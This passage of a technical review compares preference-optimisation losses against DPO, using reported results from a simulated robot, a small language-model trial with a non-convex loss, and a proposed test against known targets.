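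Alfano and colleagues come closer to a controlled test, because they know the true reward. They work in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with a four-legged robot that has already learned to walk. The new task penalises the use of one leg. The original agent scores 1,700 on this task, and an agent trained for it scores 3,900. The preference data consist of 1,280 pairs of recorded walks, which a simulated judge compares using the Bradley–Terry model. In some versions, they flip 10% or 30% of the labels at random. In the mixed-quality version, each walk comes from one of the two agents, chosen at random, so many pairs show the same agent twice.

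Each figure below is the average score of 25 trained agents, with standard errors between about 50 and 160. One-step methods train on imitation and preferences together, while two-step methods train on imitation first, then on preferences.

| Objective | Clean data | Mixed quality | 10% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3,528 | 2,766 | 3,082 | 1,519 |
| Linear loss | 3,774 | 2,841 | 3,617 | 1,569 |
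| Two-step, learned generator | 3,551 | 2,784 | 3,190 | 1,569 |
| Two-step, learned generator and pairwise loss | 3,701 | 3,178 | 3,490 | 2,074 |
| One-step, everything learned | 3,931 | 3,244 | 3,834 | 3,417 |

The two-step versions in the table learned from data with 10% of the labels flipped, and the one-step version from data with 30% flipped. These objectives have an advantage on this task because the search selected them for their scores on it.

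The third row is the most informative about KL. There, the search could change the generator of the Bregman penalty but not the logistic loss, and it recovered DPO. Scores rose substantially only when the search could also change the pairwise loss. In this environment, then, the gains over DPO in the two-step class came from changing the pairwise loss, not from replacing KL.

The losses that did well are not proper in the sense needed to recover preferences. The linear loss rewards log-probability on the chosen walk, with weight λ, and penalises it on the rejected one. With λ = 1, it widens the gap between two walks without limit whenever one wins more than half of their comparisons. The best learned loss for noisy data has a stronger gradient the further the chosen walk is ahead. The gradients from wins and defeats therefore can't balance at any gap in favour of the preferred walk, and only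 the accompanying imitation term can restrain the policy.

These losses still earn high scores because the score is the reward without a penalty for leaving the reference policy. The comparisons also contain little information about preference strength. The two agents' scores differ by about 2,200, so the better agent's walk is practically certain to win under the Bradley–Terry model unless the judge rescales the rewards. Flipping labels then gives every such pair the same preference rate, 90% or 70%, regardless of the difference in reward.

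The learned pairwise losses transferred poorly to language models. Alfano and colleagues suspect that pushing ever harder works only when the data cover most situations, as they do for the robot. They had more success with TA-MPO, a hand-designed objective that begins with ordinary fine-tuning and gradually switches to SimPO's loss. With its best schedule, TA-MPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval for all three combinations of model and dataset, including by 41.6% to 32.8% on Mistral 7B. Adjusting for length narrowed the Mistral result to 30.6% against 29.5%, and DPO won one of the other two comparisons. Because TA-MPO uses only logarithms, its success is not evidence for departing from KL.

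### A small trial of a non-convex loss

Zhou and colleagues argue that a preference loss need not be convex, and illustrate this with a toy experiment. Their loss equals the exponential loss, e^(−h), when the gap h in favour of the chosen response is at least log(2/a). Below that point it bends and levels off at a. The gradient from a single comparison, taken with respect to h, therefore never exceeds a/2 in magnitude, whereas the gradient of the exponential loss is unbounded.

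As a goes to plus infinity, the bend moves to ever more negative gaps and the loss approaches the exponential loss. The main text of the paper has minus infinity here, which is a sign error. The logarithm of 2/a does not exist for negative a, and the appendix defines the loss only for a of at least 2.

A Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters was trained on UltraFeedback for 200 steps of eight comparisons each, then compared on AlpacaEval 2 with the same model trained under the exponential loss. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the answers. The figures are averages of two runs.

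| a | Gap below which the loss differs from the exponential | Highest preference with a finite minimum | Win rate against the exponential loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.41 | 69% | 53.0% |
| 6 | −1.10 | 90% | 54.5% |
| 10 | −1.61 | 96% | 44.6% |

The third column is calculated from the formula. The gap that minimises the expected loss is finite only if the odds of the preference are below a²/4.

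The version with a = 10 shows the largest deviation from a 50% win rate, but it should be closest to 50% if the win rates reflected the loss alone, because it is the most similar to the exponential loss. The two losses differ only when the chosen response trails by more than 1.61, and every gap starts at zero. Random variation between runs is a likely explanation, and two runs are too few to rule it out. Zhou and colleagues say that the experiment cannot support firm conclusions.

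The trial shows that a non-convex loss can train a language model without obvious harm. It gives no evidence on whether such a loss recovers preference strengths, and it doesn't compare the loss with DPO, because the baseline is the exponential loss.

### A test with a known target

None of these results gives the distance between a trained policy and the target of its own objective. Measuring that distance is easy if the problem is small enough. An experimenter chooses a handful of responses, assigns their rewards and reference probabilities, and computes each method's target exactly. A simulated annotator then compares every pair repeatedly, according to the Bradley–Terry model. The policy is a list of adjustable probabilities, so the limits of a neural network don't affect the results. The experimenter trains a policy with each method until the loss stops falling, then repeats the training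 with more and more comparisons.

If a method recovers its target, the distance should shrink towards zero as the number of comparisons grows. For DPO in the running example, with N comparisons spread equally over the three pairs, a standard large-sample approximation puts the average distance at about 0.75/√N, which is 0.043 for 300 comparisons, 0.014 for 3,000 and 0.004 for 30,000. If a loss misses the target, the distance levels off above zero. It should settle near 0.17 with a margin of 1 and near 0.47 with the absolute loss, so a few hundred comparisons would be enough to detect either miss.

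Each method has to be measured against its own target. Forward KL's target is 0.07 away from DPO's, so an experimenter who measured every method against DPO's target would wrongly conclude that f-DPO with forward KL fails.

The test should also vary how often each pair occurs. For f-DPO with the chi-squared divergence at β = 0.25, the target gives A no probability. If all pairs are equally common, training misses this target by only 0.004, which would take tens of thousands of comparisons to detect, but if 90% of the comparisons are between A and B, it misses by 0.154. Running DPO on the same skewed data would serve as a control, since its distance from its target should still shrink to zero, only more slowly.

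For SquaredPO, the experimenter would need several starting points, because its loss can have more than one minimum.

A second stage could replace the list of probabilities with a real language model restricted to, say, eight single-token responses, so that the experimenter can still read off every probability. If a method passes the first stage and fails here, the cause is the model or the optimiser, not the loss. Longer responses, some of them absent from the comparisons, would then show how the network generalises where the loss does not determine the probabilities.

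Researchers could run a partial version of the test on human data. Nobody knows the true rewards, but many people can judge the same held-out pair, and researchers can compare their preference rate with the sigmoid of the gap in implicit rewards. With 100 judgements of a pair, a rate of 73% has a standard error of about 4 points, so averaging over a few hundred pairs would detect modest distortions. A model with a high win rate could fail this test badly, for instance by predicting 99% when people split 60–40.
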